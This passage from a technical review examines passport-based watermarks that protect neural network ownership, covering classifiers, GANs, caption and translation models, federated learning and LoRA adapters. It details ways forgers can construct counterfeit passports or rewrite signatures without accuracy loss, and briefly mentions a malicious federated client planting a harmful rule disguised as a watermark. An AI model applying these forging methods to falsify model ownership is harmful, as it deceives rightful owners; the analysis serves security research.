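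Both tests changed the network's weights but not its structure. *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation* (2023) described a structural attack that expanded the kernels of a ResNet-18 with a V2-style passport until the extracted signature no longer matched. The 2019 removal results therefore apply only to ordinary fine-tuning and pruning.

### Three forgers

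Fan and colleagues divided the forgers in ambiguity attacks into three types by what they know. The first type has only the weights and tries random passports, which reduced accuracy to the level of guessing on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

The second forger also has the original training and test data, and he trains new factors for the frozen kernels, as the attacker in the May tests did. On CIFAR-10 he reached at best 84% with AlexNet and 70% with ResNet-18, about 7 and 25 points below the genuine passport in V1. For CIFAR-100, the paper's main account of the attack gives 44% and 35%, while a later passage in the extended version gives 40% and 38%. Both pairs are more than 20 points below the genuine passport. The summary table in the conference version lists the schemes separately, with 30–45% for V1 and 20–30% for V2 and V3.

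This forger could have found the genuine factors, which give AlexNet 90.91% accuracy, so his search stopped well short of a solution that existed. The experiment measured how far one search method got in the time it had, and a better method could get further without any change to the model.

The third forger is an insider who holds the genuine passport and knows the signature. An ambiguity attack by someone who has the genuine passport is called an oracle-passport attack. A reviewer of the paper by Fan and colleagues complained that they had tried only one way of reverse-engineering a passport. The reviewer suggested freezing the weights and pushing the new passport as far as possible from the original while keeping the loss of accuracy small. Fan and colleagues ran this attack and credited the reviewer in a caption.

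If the insider kept all the signs, the network still worked almost perfectly, even when his passport was quite different from the original. If he changed about 10% of them, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell by about 5 points, and if he changed half, it fell by about 50 points. Fan and colleagues concluded that the insider can't succeed, because a passport with the old signs still encodes the owner's signature and one with new signs fails the fidelity check.

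This argument holds as long as any useful change to the signature lowers accuracy by more than the check allows. But two random lower-case letters differ in about 2.5 of their 8 ASCII bits, so replacing a ten-letter name with another takes only about 25 sign changes, less than 3% of AlexNet's 896 signs. The insider test has no results between no changes and 10%. In the earlier CIFAR-10 test, the misspelled signature had about 20 wrong signs and lowered AlexNet's accuracy by eight points, which suggests that changing even a short name does substantial damage. It's less clear what would happen if the insider tuned the remaining factors to compensate.

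Every customer is in this insider's position under V1, but under V2 and V3 the insider would have to be an employee or someone who had seen the passport in an earlier dispute.

### Where the thresholds came from

Fan and colleagues set fidelity thresholds of 3% for AlexNet and 20% for ResNet-18, basing both on the attacks they had just run.

The two thresholds are hard to justify except by how the forgeries performed. A threshold ought to reflect how much a genuine passport might reduce accuracy, and in these experiments a genuine passport reduced ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 no more than AlexNet's. But the best forgery fell 7 points short on AlexNet and 25 points short on ResNet-18, and each threshold is set just below that gap. For a ResNet-18 that scores 94.62% with its own passport, a threshold of 20% would accept any passport that reached 74.62%, which is less than five points above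 the best forgery of 2019. It would also accept an insider who changed 10% of the signs, if the change lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by about the 5 points that Fan and colleagues report.

A fixed threshold also needs fixed test data. The reviewer who objected to the thresholds asked whether the owner has to choose the test data before training, and whether the attacker also knows the data. If the claimant can choose the data at the time of the dispute, he has one more thing to adjust, which Ratakonda and colleagues had warned against in 1998. The owner could avoid this by filing the test data, the target accuracy and the threshold with a third party before releasing the model. The scheme would then depend on a dated record, as the trigger sets of Adi and colleagues did.

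### What Proposition 2 leaves open

Proposition 2 assumes that every forged passport lowers accuracy by more than the threshold, but simple linear algebra shows that this is false for the passport layer.

Fan and colleagues expected security to come from the dependence between the factors and the kernels. That dependence binds the owner, who chooses the passport before training. It hardly binds a forger, who starts with finished kernels and can choose any passport he likes. Convolution and averaging are both linear operations, so for fixed kernels the scale factors of a layer are

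γ = A p

where p is a list of all the numbers in the passport P_γ, and A is a matrix that anyone can compute from the kernels. In AlexNet's last passport layer, p has 256 × 8 × 8 = 16,384 entries and γ has 256. Now take any list d for which A d = 0. Then

A(p + d) = A p + A d = A p = γ

so the passport p + d gives exactly the same scale factors as the genuine one, and the model has exactly the same accuracy. There are at least 16,384 − 256 = 16,128 independent directions in which to choose d, and the biases allow the same trick. The model therefore has endlessly many other passports that cost it no accuracy at all.

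This explains why the insider's passport could be so different from the original and still work. It doesn't by itself give a forger a rival claim, because he has to know the genuine factors to use the equation, and the passports he gets from it reproduce the owner's signs.

The more serious consequence is that a forger who finds a working set of factors with different signs can construct a passport that produces them, because A p = γ has a solution for every γ unless the rows of A happen to be dependent. A verifier could make this harder by accepting only passports that come from natural pictures, but the 2019 definition contains no such rule, and Fan and colleagues themselves allowed random patterns. The scheme's security therefore depends on whether the same kernels work with another set of factors, and how hard it is to find one. Proposition 2 is not relevant to either question, and the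 experiments cover only the searches that Fan and colleagues tried.

In 2023, Chen, Tian and colleagues presented a better search in *Effective Ambiguity Attack Against Passport-based DNN Intellectual Property Protection Schemes*. Using less than 10% of the training data, they forged passports that kept the network's accuracy within 2% of its accuracy with the genuine one. These forgeries would pass the fidelity check at either threshold.

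### From the conference paper to DeepIPR

According to the meta-review of the paper by Fan and colleagues, the conference's reviewers discussed ambiguity attacks, the method's weak spot, at length. They then agreed that the rebuttal had dealt with most of their concerns, and the paper was recommended for acceptance.

*DeepIPR* (Fan, Ng and colleagues, 2022), the journal version, went online in 2021 and came out in print in October 2022, with Qiang Yang as a fourth author. A publication list at the University of Malaya describes it as an extension of the conference paper. The journal abstract repeats the 2019 claims almost word for word and mentions no fourth scheme or proof that forgery is hard. The extended manuscript of November 2019 already contained much of what the short conference paper had left out, including the timings, the readable signature and the decay of the trigger sets.

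The code changed more visibly in September 2022, when Fan and colleagues fixed bugs and added a sign-flipping attack and an ImageNet experiment. Later researchers mostly call the method by the journal paper's title, and *CHIP* lists the conference and journal papers as a single scheme called DeepIPR.

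## Passport-aware normalization: a separate branch for the key (2020)

Fan and colleagues switched from batch normalization to group normalization because batch normalization failed when one network had to work in two modes, with and without a passport. The switch caused most of the accuracy loss of schemes V2 and V3 on CIFAR-100. *Passport-aware Normalization for Deep Model Protection* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) traced the failure to the averages that batch normalization stores, and gave each mode its own set. In this design, users receive a network with ordinary batch normalization layers. The owner keeps a second set of normalization settings, the passport-aware branch, and adds it to a suspect model in a dispute.

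### Why the two modes ruin each other

Batch normalization relies on running averages when the network is in use. In V2 training, batches with and without the passport update the same averages.

The two modes share their kernels, so the first normalization layer receives the same inputs in both. It then applies different scale factors and biases in each mode, so the next convolution receives different inputs, and the channels have different statistics from there on.

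Suppose a channel deep in the network averages 2 in ordinary use and −1 with the passport, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. Training goes well because the layer centres each batch on that batch's own mean. The running average, which both kinds of batch update in turn, settles near 0.5. After training, the layer subtracts this average in both cases, so the channel is centred on 1.5 in ordinary use and −1.5 with the passport, instead of 0. If the scale factor is positive and the bias is zero, the ReLU that follows passes nearly all values in the first case and sets nearly all of them to zero in the second. The next layer receives these distorted inputs and adds its own error. This is why Fan and colleagues saw good training accuracy and poor test accuracy.

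Zhang and colleagues ran the 2019 code with batch normalization left in to measure how much accuracy was lost. An unprotected ResNet-18 scored 76.60% on CIFAR-100. With the 2019 passports, its deployment accuracy was 1.90% and its verification accuracy 3.10%, where random guessing gives 1%. On CIFAR-10, its deployment accuracy fell from 95.15% to 21.99%. AlexNet lost less on CIFAR-10, falling from 91.20% to 71.57%, perhaps because it has fewer layers for the error to build up in.

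Group normalization avoids the problem because it stores no averages, but these networks do worse with it even without a passport. After the switch, ResNet-18 lost 4.2 points on CIFAR-100 and 1.5 on CIFAR-10, and AlexNet lost 3.5 and 0.8. Zhang and colleagues also tested PointNet, which recognizes an object from a set of points on its surface. It lost 1.3 points on ModelNet and 0.2 on ShapeNet, two collections of 3D shapes.

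### Two branches over the same kernels

The 2020 layer has one formula for each mode:

without the passport: x̂ = γ₀(x − μ₀)/σ₀ + β₀

with the passport: x̂ = γ₁(x − μ₁)/σ₁ + β₁

The first line is an ordinary normalization layer, with a scale factor γ₀ and bias β₀ learned freely during training. The second line is the passport-aware branch, which has its own running averages, μ₁ and σ₁, updated only on batches that use the passport. In the example above, the layer would store a mean of 2 for ordinary use and −1 for the passport, so each mode would be centred correctly.

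The second change concerns how the passport produces γ₁ and β₁. The 2019 layer used the averages Avg(W ∗ P_γ) and Avg(W ∗ P_β) directly as scale factors and biases. Zhang and colleagues compute the same averages, which they call wp_γ and wp_β (wp for short), but pass them through a small learned network:

γ₁ = w₂ᵀ g(w₁ᵀ(wp_γ)) and β₁ = w₂ᵀ g(w₁ᵀ(wp_β))

Here w₁ and w₂ are weight matrices trained along with the kernels, and g is a leaky ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones. Each matrix mixes all the channels, so every scale factor can depend on every entry of wp_γ.

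Zhang and colleagues argue that the fixed formula of 2019 made features computed with the passport incompatible with those computed without it, so training for one mode interfered with training for the other. The learned network can use w₁ and w₂ to turn the kernel's passport average into a suitable factor, so the average itself no longer has to be one.

After training, the owner removes the passport-aware branch and keeps w₁, w₂, μ₁, σ₁ and the passports secret. The shipped network has the same structure as an unprotected one and takes the same amount of computation to run.

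### The signature moves away from the scale factor

Zhang and colleagues read the signature from the signs of wp, before wp enters the learned network, whereas Fan and colleagues read it from the scale factors themselves. The sign loss also acts on wp and covers both wp_γ and wp_β, so each channel carries two bits instead of one.

This constrains the classifier less. The kernel must still give wp the prescribed sign, but the learned network can produce a scale factor of either sign, so the signature no longer determines which channels are inverted.

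The drawback is that the signature is less closely tied to the model's accuracy. In the earlier toy case for the passport layer, the genuine passport gave a value of 0.34 and a forged one gave −0.38. Suppose the learned network consists of two numbers, w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2. The genuine passport then produces a scale factor of 0.68, while the forged one produces a tiny negative factor that nearly silences the channel. But with w₁ = −1 and w₂ = 1.79, the forged passport also produces 0.68, so the channel works exactly as it did before, although its signature bit has changed.

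In the 2019 design, a wrong bit inverts the channel no matter who presents the passport, but in the 2020 design it does harm only if the learned network is the one the owner trained. Whoever supplies that network's matrices, w₁ and w₂, therefore decides which signatures give good accuracy, and the stolen model contains neither matrix.

### Accuracy with and without the passport

The next table gives deployment accuracy, then verification accuracy, in percent. The figures for the 2019 design come from the rerun by Zhang and colleagues.

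| | Unprotected, batch norm. | 2019 design, group norm. | 2020 design, group norm. | 2020 design, batch norm. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 91.20 | 87.73 / 86.31 | 89.01 / 88.37 | 90.00 / 89.97 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 68.57 | 61.08 / 59.80 | 63.01 / 60.43 | 66.47 / 63.95 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 95.15 | 92.46 / 91.46 | 92.82 / 91.60 | 94.25 / 93.66 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 76.60 | 67.19 / 64.51 | 69.99 / 66.48 | 74.40 / 73.54 |
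| PointNet, ModelNet | 90.20 | 86.94 / 86.77 | 88.19 / 87.82 | 90.20 / 89.35 |
| PointNet, ShapeNet | 99.57 | 99.03 / 98.97 | 99.14 / 98.93 | 99.31 / 99.47 |

With batch normalization, the 2020 design lowered deployment accuracy by at most 2.2 points, and PointNet on ModelNet had no loss. Verification accuracy stayed within 2.6 points of deployment accuracy in all six cases, so each genuine passport would pass a fidelity check with a threshold of 3%, though the one for AlexNet on CIFAR-100 would pass only narrowly.

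The comparison with the 2019 design probably favours the 2020 design too much. On ResNet-18 and CIFAR-100, the older design reached a deployment accuracy of 67.19% in Zhang and colleagues' rerun, but Fan and colleagues had reported 72.10% for V3. Against that figure, the 2020 design's advantage shrinks from 7.2 points to 2.3. Fan and colleagues put passports only in the last block of the network, whereas Zhang and colleagues protect every normalization layer by default. If they also did so in the rerun, the extra passport layers may account for much of its lower accuracy.

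Zhang and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 with passports in only the last three normalization layers. Its deployment accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 76.22%, within half a point of the unprotected network. This version is fairer to compare with the 2019 design, since both have passports only near the end. The gain over the 2019 design is about four points, almost exactly the accuracy lost by switching to group normalization. However, protecting fewer layers also reduces the number of signature bits the network can hold. The paper gives no forgery results for this lighter version, and its attack results are for the less accurate default design.

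### Which change did the work

To separate the effects of the two changes, Zhang and colleagues trained networks with neither change, with separate statistics only, and with both. Three of the six rows show the pattern, with deployment accuracy listed first and verification accuracy second, both in percent.

| | Neither | Separate statistics | Separate statistics and learned network |
|---|---|---|---|
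| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 70.07 / 13.34 | 89.54 / 88.77 | 90.00 / 89.97 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 2.05 / 2.30 | 73.84 / 72.49 | 74.40 / 73.54 |
| PointNet, ModelNet | 81.00 / 4.03 | 89.72 / 89.11 | 90.20 / 89.35 |

Using separate statistics restored the network's performance in every case. Adding the learned network then raised deployment accuracy by 0.01 to 0.78 points and verification accuracy by 0.10 to 1.20 points across all six rows.

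The networks with neither change have the same two features as the 2019 design with batch normalization, so their figures ought to match the earlier rerun. For AlexNet on CIFAR-10, the deployment accuracies are close (70.07% and 71.57%), but the verification accuracies are 13.34% and 76.12%. The damage that shared averages do to a given mode seems to vary a lot from run to run.

One NeurIPS reviewer of *Passport-aware Normalization for Deep Model Protection* (2020) called the method somewhat incremental over the 2019 work and thought the learned network brought only a very small improvement. The reviewer kept that rating after reading the reply to the reviews. The meta-reviewer also described the method as incremental, with added complexity, but found enough new ideas to accept the paper.

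The learned network may matter more with group normalization. Neither branch stores averages in that case, so separate statistics can't explain why the 2020 design's deployment accuracy was 2.8 points higher than the 2019 design's for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. But an owner who can use batch normalization has little reason to choose group normalization, and with batch normalization most of the benefit comes from storing a second mean and deviation for each channel.

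### The cost of training a second branch

By default, half of all training steps use the passport-aware branch. One reviewer estimated that training takes at least twice as long as normal, which agrees with what Fan and colleagues had measured for V2. Training the two branches at the same time instead of alternately gave similar accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues then cut the passport branch's share of training steps from 50% to 10% for PointNet on ShapeNet. At 10%, the owner runs one passport step for every nine ordinary ones, which adds about 11% to training time if both kinds take equally long. Verification accuracy fell from 99.47% to 99.31% and deployment accuracy rose from 99.31% to 99.36%, so the cut had almost no effect on accuracy.

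For a large model, increasing training by 11% would be much easier to accept than doubling it. However, ShapeNet is the easiest of the six tests. Even the PointNet with shared averages, the configuration that ruined ResNet-18, reached 96.05% there in deployment. CIFAR-100, where the two modes interfere much more, would have been a better test of whether a tenth of the training is enough for a passport.

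### Fine-tuning and pruning

For the first removal test, Zhang and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with both branches and fine-tuned them for a new task without the passport-aware branch, as a thief would. The table gives accuracy on the new task and the signature detection rate, both as percentages.

| | Unprotected, accuracy | 2019 design, accuracy | 2020 design, accuracy | 2019 design, signature | 2020 design, signature |
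|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to CIFAR-100 | 66.16 | 61.79 | 63.74 | 98.70 | 98.88 |
| ResNet-18 to CIFAR-100 | 75.71 | 71.06 | 73.92 | 98.57 | 98.26 |
| AlexNet to Caltech-101 | 74.25 | 72.43 | 74.75 | 99.92 | 100.00 |
| ResNet-18 to Caltech-101 | 79.66 | 72.88 | 77.91 | 99.98 | 99.97 |

The signature survived about equally well in both designs. Networks with the 2020 design adapted better to new tasks, which is good for honest licensees. On Caltech-101, the protected AlexNet slightly outperformed the unprotected one.

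Like the 2019 detection rates, these look like percentages of matching bits. The main convolutions of a ResNet-18 have 3,904 channels in total, so a rate of 98.26% would mean about 68 wrong bits with one bit per channel, or about 136 with two, and either match would still be far better than chance.

Fine-tuning for a new task is a bigger problem for the proof. Zhang and colleagues propose the fidelity check for a stolen model that still performs its original task. For a model that has changed tasks, they rely on the signature alone. But wp is linear in the passport, like the scale factors of 2019, so a forger can construct a passport that produces any signs he wants. Retraining the model for another task therefore brings back the ambiguity that passports were supposed to remove.

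After Zhang and colleagues pruned 90% of the weights, at least 90% of the signature was still readable in every network. In 2019, Fan and colleagues could read about 70% of the signature after pruning the same share of weights. The two teams used the same pruning method but protected different numbers of layers, so the newer formula may not explain the improvement.

As in V3, the owner can also train the network on a trigger set, here about 100 images or point sets from outside the task's data. A reviewer asked why the owner would then still need a passport. The reason is that trigger sets can be forged, as the 2019 work showed. The 2020 fine-tuning results cover only the signature, so they give no reason to think that these trigger sets survived fine-tuning any better than those of 2019.

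### Two forgers with their hands tied

The first forger in the 2020 tests doesn't know the real passport. He starts from random values and improves them by gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment also used to train the network, until his forged passport gives the best accuracy he can get. Zhang and colleagues averaged the results over ten forged passports for each network.

| | 2019 design, forged passport | 2020 design, forged passport | 2020 design, genuine passport |
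|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 62.88 | 44.00 | 89.97 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 9.27 | 4.88 | 63.95 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 54.37 | 41.23 | 93.66 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 11.50 | 7.46 | 73.54 |
| PointNet, ModelNet | 19.90 | 6.63 | 89.35 |
| PointNet, ShapeNet | 77.20 | 37.46 | 99.47 |

All the forgeries against the 2020 design fell far short. The random passports scored about 10% on CIFAR-10, 1% on CIFAR-100, 4.03% on ModelNet and 31.46% on ShapeNet before optimization, and in several cases the search hardly improved on those scores.

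These low scores depend as much on the search as on the design. Fan and colleagues had reached between 35% and 44% on CIFAR-100 against the same 2019 design, while Zhang and colleagues reached only 9% to 12%. Different settings are unlikely to explain the gap, because the code that Zhang and colleagues released takes its settings mainly from the 2019 work. More passport layers or a weaker search might explain it.

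The second forger is the insider from the 2019 tests, who starts with the genuine passport and flips some of the signs of wp while trying to keep accuracy high. Zhang and colleagues report results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. With 10% of the signs flipped, accuracy was 6.21% under the 2020 design and 55.73% under the 2019 design. With 20% flipped, it was 6.10% and 47.73%, and with 30% flipped, it was 4.76% and 14.51%.

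Under the older design, the genuine passport scored 64.51% in the same rerun. The insider who flipped a tenth of the signs scored about 9 points lower, and the one who flipped a fifth scored about 17 points lower. Both would have passed the 20% threshold that Fan and colleagues had set for ResNet-18, but under the 2020 design both would fail any reasonable threshold.

Under the 2020 design, accuracy stays between 4.76% and 6.21% whether the insider flips a tenth of the signs or all of them. This is probably because w₁ and w₂ have only received the values of one passport. Training adjusted them to turn those values into good factors but didn't constrain what they do with others, so even a modest change can produce useless factors. The forgery tests compare only the complete 2020 design with the 2019 one. They don't include a model with separate statistics alone, so they can't establish how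 much of the resistance comes from the learned network.

Both tests also place limits on the forger that a real thief wouldn't face. They measure how well the owner's passport-aware branch works with a forged passport, so the forger can change the passport but can't retrain w₁ and w₂, replace μ₁ and σ₁, or add parts of his own. A thief who has only the shipped model doesn't have the owner's branch. In a dispute he would have to present a branch along with his passport, as the owner does, and he could build that branch however he liked.

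The thief wouldn't need any training data. The stolen model already contains γ₀, β₀, μ₀ and σ₀, a complete set of normalization settings that works with its kernels. For each layer, he solves the linear equations for a pair of passports whose wp values have the signs of his own signature. He then chooses w₁ and w₂ so that the learned network turns wp_γ into γ₀ and wp_β into β₀. The network has to give the right output for only two inputs, so two hidden values between w₁ and w₂ are enough. He also copies μ₀ and σ₀ into his branch. With his passport inserted, the model computes exactly what it computes without one, so his verification accuracy equals the deployment accuracy. On ResNet-18 and CIFAR-100, he would score 74.40%, while the owner's passport scores 73.54%.

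The 2020 verification procedure has no rule against this. An owner could guard against it by filing w₁, w₂ and the passports with a third party before releasing the model, as with a trigger set. In 2023, Chen and colleagues did allow the forger to use trainable parts of his own, including a two-layer network much like the one Zhang and colleagues had added for protection.

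## Secret keys in image generators, recurrent networks and adapters (2020–2025)

The passport designs of 2019 and 2020 have two parts: a secret key that the model's performance depends on, and a signature in the signs of the numbers that the key produces. Both parts also work in PointNet, which processes 3D shapes instead of photographs but is still a classifier built from similar layers. From 2020, researchers, including several who had built the first passports, tried to protect models that generate images, write captions or translate sentences. Several of their designs kept only one of the two parts.

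### Generators keep the signature and lose the key

A generative adversarial network trains a generator, which makes images, against a discriminator, which tries to tell them from real ones. Ong, Chan and colleagues (2021) sought to protect the generator in *Protecting Intellectual Property of Generative Adversarial Networks from Ambiguity Attacks*. They first confirmed that the 2017 watermark of Uchida and colleagues was as easy to forge in generators as in classifiers. With a counterfeit key, they extracted a counterfeit bit string from two generators without error, just as they extracted the real string with the real key.

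Ong and colleagues' own design uses the passport layer's sign loss without the passport. The generator's normalization layers store their scale factors as ordinary free parameters, and the sign loss acts on them directly. The factors don't depend on a secret key, so anyone who has the generator can run it. Ong and colleagues tested DCGAN, which makes small pictures from random numbers; SRGAN, which enlarges photographs; and CycleGAN, which turns labelled maps of street scenes into photographs. At one bit per channel, these hold 448, 2,112 and 5,248 bits respectively.

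The signature barely affects image quality. The Fréchet inception distance (FID), a common measure for generators, compares generated images with real ones, and lower is better. On CIFAR-10, DCGAN's FID was 26.54 without protection and 26.27 with it.

For black-box verification, Ong and colleagues trained each generator to print a logo in the corner of its image when it receives a special input. For DCGAN, that input is a list of 128 random numbers with five set to −10. An attacker who trained in a new logo ruined the old one in all three generators, but the signature survived without an error. Training with both logo and signature took 17% to 26% longer, and the signature accounted for only one to four percentage points of that increase.

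To test forgery, Ong and colleagues flipped some of the signs. With 10% flipped, DCGAN's FID rose from 26 to 91, and they concluded that nobody could insert a new signature without ruining the images. But this is wrong, because a forger can compensate for each flip. If he multiplies the preceding convolution's kernel by −1, the value x that enters the normalization layer becomes −x. If he also changes the signs of the stored mean μ and of γ, the two minus signs in γ(x − μ)/σ cancel and the output stays exactly the same. He can therefore write any name into all 448 signs of DCGAN in a few seconds, without data or training, and without changing the images. With a passport layer, he would also have to present a passport that produced the new factors, whereas here the verifier can check only the signs.

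Some of the same researchers had already noticed a related weakness. In *Protect, Show, Attend and Tell*, Lim, Chan and colleagues (2020) noted that an attacker can reorder a network's channels, which scrambles a signature stored in the weights but leaves the output unchanged. They therefore stored their own signature outside the weights.

### A key in the memory of a caption writer

Lim and colleagues worked on models that describe a photograph in a sentence. A ResNet-50 extracts features from the photograph, and a recurrent network called an LSTM writes the caption one word at a time. The LSTM carries a list of 512 numbers, the hidden state h, from each word to the next.

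Lim and colleagues first tried the 2019 passport method and found that it lowered caption quality and did little to stop forged passports from working. They scored captions with CIDEr-D, which measures agreement with captions written by people. On MS-COCO, a large collection of captioned photographs, the unprotected model scored 94.30, the model with passports scored 84.45, and the same model with a forged passport scored 83.00. They took this as evidence that methods made for classifiers don't suit captioning, but the reason may be narrower. Their ResNet-50 was already trained on ImageNet, and Fan and colleagues had found in 2019 that the scale factors of passport layers added to a trained network can get stuck at zero. If that happened here, the passport layers would have contributed little to the captions, whichever passport was used.

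In their own design, the key K enters the hidden state directly. At every step, the LSTM replaces h_{t−1}, the state left by the previous word, with

K + h_{t−1} or K ⊗ h_{t−1}

where ⊗ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. K is a list of 512 entries, each +1 or −1. The owner makes it by turning a text into bits and multiplying them by a random pattern of signs, so that similar texts give very different keys. A sign loss on h adds the signature.

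With the genuine key, the multiplying version scored 91.60 on MS-COCO. A forged key that matched the genuine one in 75% of its entries cut the score by almost half, and some captions became repetitive, such as "a man and a man and a man". The protection added less than 2% to training time because the model trains in only one mode.

Someone who has the key can easily remove it, though. The LSTM multiplies its hidden state h by a weight matrix U, and U(K + h) = UK + Uh. Since UK is constant, anyone who knows K can add UK to the network's biases and discard the key. In the version that multiplies the hidden state by the key, they can fold K into U instead. Lim and colleagues also allow the owner to embed the key in the model so that users need only supply a photograph, but then anyone who steals the model also gets the key.

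They adapted the key to a stronger captioning model called Up-Down, whose CIDEr-D score was 111.13 without protection, 101.93 with the genuine key and 84.33 with a forged one. The formula for this version includes a number C, which is 1 if the key is genuine and 0 if it is forged. If C is 1, the model adds the key to the hidden state; if C is 0, it adds the key to the image features, which damages them. The damage therefore depends on a prior check of whether the key is genuine, not on the network's own response to the key, and a thief who controls the program could alter that check.

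The signature was less durable than in classifiers. After a model trained on one set of captions was trained further on another, 70% to 73% of the bits still matched, too few to read a name. Moving the signature into the hidden state doesn't stop the reordering attack either, because a thief can reorder or negate an LSTM's hidden units and adjust the weights that take them as input to match.

Lim and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew the training procedure, the data and the key, and who retrained the model with a different key and signature. After this attack on MS-COCO, the multiplying version still scored 89.6, but only 68% of the owner's bits matched. They call this the worst case and concede that the owner has to keep the key and the training details secret, which makes it hard to publish the model.

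### A gate computed from a second sentence

Tan, Wong and Chan (2022), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Approach for Intellectual Property Rights Protection*, objected that the captioning key applies the same shift or scale at every step. Their key is a sequence, like the input. For a translation model, it is a sentence or a batch of sentences, with each word represented as a list of numbers. The network reads the key k alongside the real input x and computes a gate from it at each step t:

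g_t = σ(W_i k_t + b_i + W_h h^k_{t−1} + b_h)

Here h^k is the hidden state that the key produces, and σ maps each result to between 0 and 1. The network then multiplies the hidden state of the real input by g_t. The weights W_i and W_h belong to a gate that the recurrent network already has, so the design adds no parameters. The signs of the first hidden state that the key produces encode the signature, one bit per hidden unit, so a layer with 1,000 units can hold 125 characters.

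All the models Tan and colleagues tested also work without a key, because they were trained on the sum of the losses with and without the gate. The table gives accuracy in percent, except for translation, where it gives BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. The wrong-key figures are averages over 50 counterfeit keys.

| | Unprotected | No key | Genuine key | Wrong key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
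| Classifying questions, LSTM | 87.88 | 86.71 | 86.92 | 76.03 |
| Classifying questions, GRU | 88.48 | 87.46 | 87.64 | 84.11 |
| Translating English to French | 29.33 | 29.60 | 29.74 | 14.92 |
| Reading digits pixel by pixel, LSTM | 98.38 | 98.36 | 98.37 | 18.36 |

A wrong key damages some networks much more than others. A GRU, a simpler relative of the LSTM, lost only 3.5 points on question classification, so a fidelity check with a tolerance of four points would accept an average random key. The LSTM that classified digits dropped nearly to chance. Sequence length probably matters, because each wrong gate distorts the state that the next step receives, and a question has at most 30 words while a digit has hundreds of pixels. Tan and colleagues saw the same build-up of errors in translations, which tended to start correctly and then deteriorate.

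With the genuine key, the gate stays close to 1 most of the time, so the hidden state passes through almost unchanged. A forger therefore doesn't need the owner's key, because any sequence that keeps the gate close to 1 would work, and he can search for one if he has the model's weights. Testing counterfeit keys chosen without such a search gives little evidence about whether he would succeed.

When Tan and colleagues retrained a protected model to accept a second key, its scores with the original key fell by less than one point on question classification and translation, and both keys passed verification. They acknowledge that this makes ownership ambiguous and leave a full solution to future work. For now they rely on the signature, because flipping 40% of its signs cut the LSTM's accuracy on question classification from 86.21% to 60.93%. But the signs depend on the key, so a forger who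 trains in a new key can also train the first hidden state it produces to encode the forger's name, without changing the state that the owner's key produces.

Protection roughly doubled the training time for translation, from 51 hours to 102, and quadrupled it for the small question classifiers.

### Many signatures in one shared model

In federated learning, several clients each train on their own data without sharing it, and a server combines the results into one model. Each client may want proof that it contributed. *FedIPR* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2021) lets each client embed and check a private watermark. According to *Harmless Backdoor-based Client-side Watermarking in Federated Learning* (2024), a client can embed both a trigger set and a signature in the model's parameters without revealing either to the other clients.

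The signatures have to share a limited number of channels, which limits how many can fit even if performance is ignored. *Towards Practical Watermark for Deep Neural Networks in Federated Learning* (2021) defines a model's watermark capacity as the largest number of keys it can hold, with all of them still readable, before performance drops by a chosen amount δ.

In a model with 448 channels, like the DCGAN above, four clients who each want 100 bits on their own channels use 400 channels and leave 48. A fifth client has to put 52 of its bits on channels that other clients already use. Two random bits differ half the time, so about 26 of the 52 will conflict. In each conflict, one of the two clients loses a bit, because a scale factor can't be both positive and negative.

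Clients who keep their signatures secret can't divide up the channels like this. They can each use a secret matrix, as Uchida and colleagues did, and read every bit from the sign of a weighted sum of all 448 scale factors. Each bit then sets a condition on the same 448 numbers. If the conditions are independent, linear algebra guarantees a solution for up to 448 of them, again enough for four clients. Suppose that training satisfies 448 conditions out of n and the rest come out right half the time. The share of correct bits is then

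(448 + (n − 448)/2) / n

which gives these results:

| Clients | Total bits | Correct bits | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 400 | 400 | 100% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 724 | 72% |
| 20 | 2,000 | 1,224 | 61% |
| 50 | 5,000 | 2,724 | 54% |

This estimate is somewhat pessimistic. A sign is a looser condition than an exact value, and a classical result on linear classifiers shows that random sign conditions can usually all be met until they number about twice the unknowns, which would be 896 bits, or eight clients. But the scale factors also have to serve the model's task, which leaves less room for these bits. Either way, the share of matching bits falls towards 50% as clients join. With 20 clients, each would match about 61 of its 100 bits. An unrelated string would match at least that many nearly 2% of the time, so such a match would be weak evidence in a dispute.

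*Robust Client-Server Watermarking for Split Federated Learning* (2025) tries to relieve the crowding with FedMark, a later design that raises capacity using Bloom filters. These compact records can store many entries in the same set of bits, but they occasionally produce false matches. *FedSOV* (2023) addresses a different problem, whether a claimant invented the credentials afterwards, by adding unforgeable digital signatures to FedIPR.

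Trigger sets can also conflict with each other. *Harmless Backdoor-based Client-side Watermarking in Federated Learning* points out that if two clients use similar trigger patterns with different labels, the model may learn neither. A malicious client could also plant a harmful rule in the shared model and claim it is a watermark.

### A fixed matrix inside an adapter

People who adapt a large language model to a task often leave its weights W alone and train a small addition. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the most common method, the addition is the product of two thin matrices:

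W′ = W + BA

If W is a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix and the rank r is 32, B has 32 columns and A has 32 rows, so together they hold 64,000 numbers instead of a million. People share many of these adapters online, and *SEAL* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2025) proposes a passport to protect them.

The passport is a fixed r × r matrix C placed between the two trainable ones, so that the addition becomes BCA. Training adjusts B and A but never C. The owner also makes another fixed matrix, C_p, and training picks one of the two at random for each batch, so B and A learn to work with both. Afterwards, the owner splits C into two factors, C = C₁C₂, and publishes

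B′ = BC₁ and A′ = C₂A.

The product B′A′ equals BCA, so the published adapter looks and runs like any other and needs no key. The owner keeps B, A, C and C_p in case of a dispute. SEAL uses no sign loss and embeds no readable text. It retains the secret key from the original passport idea, but uses it only as evidence.

Oh and colleagues tested the adapters on eight sets of commonsense questions. The next table gives average accuracies in percent. The last two columns come from a separate comparison of the two passports.

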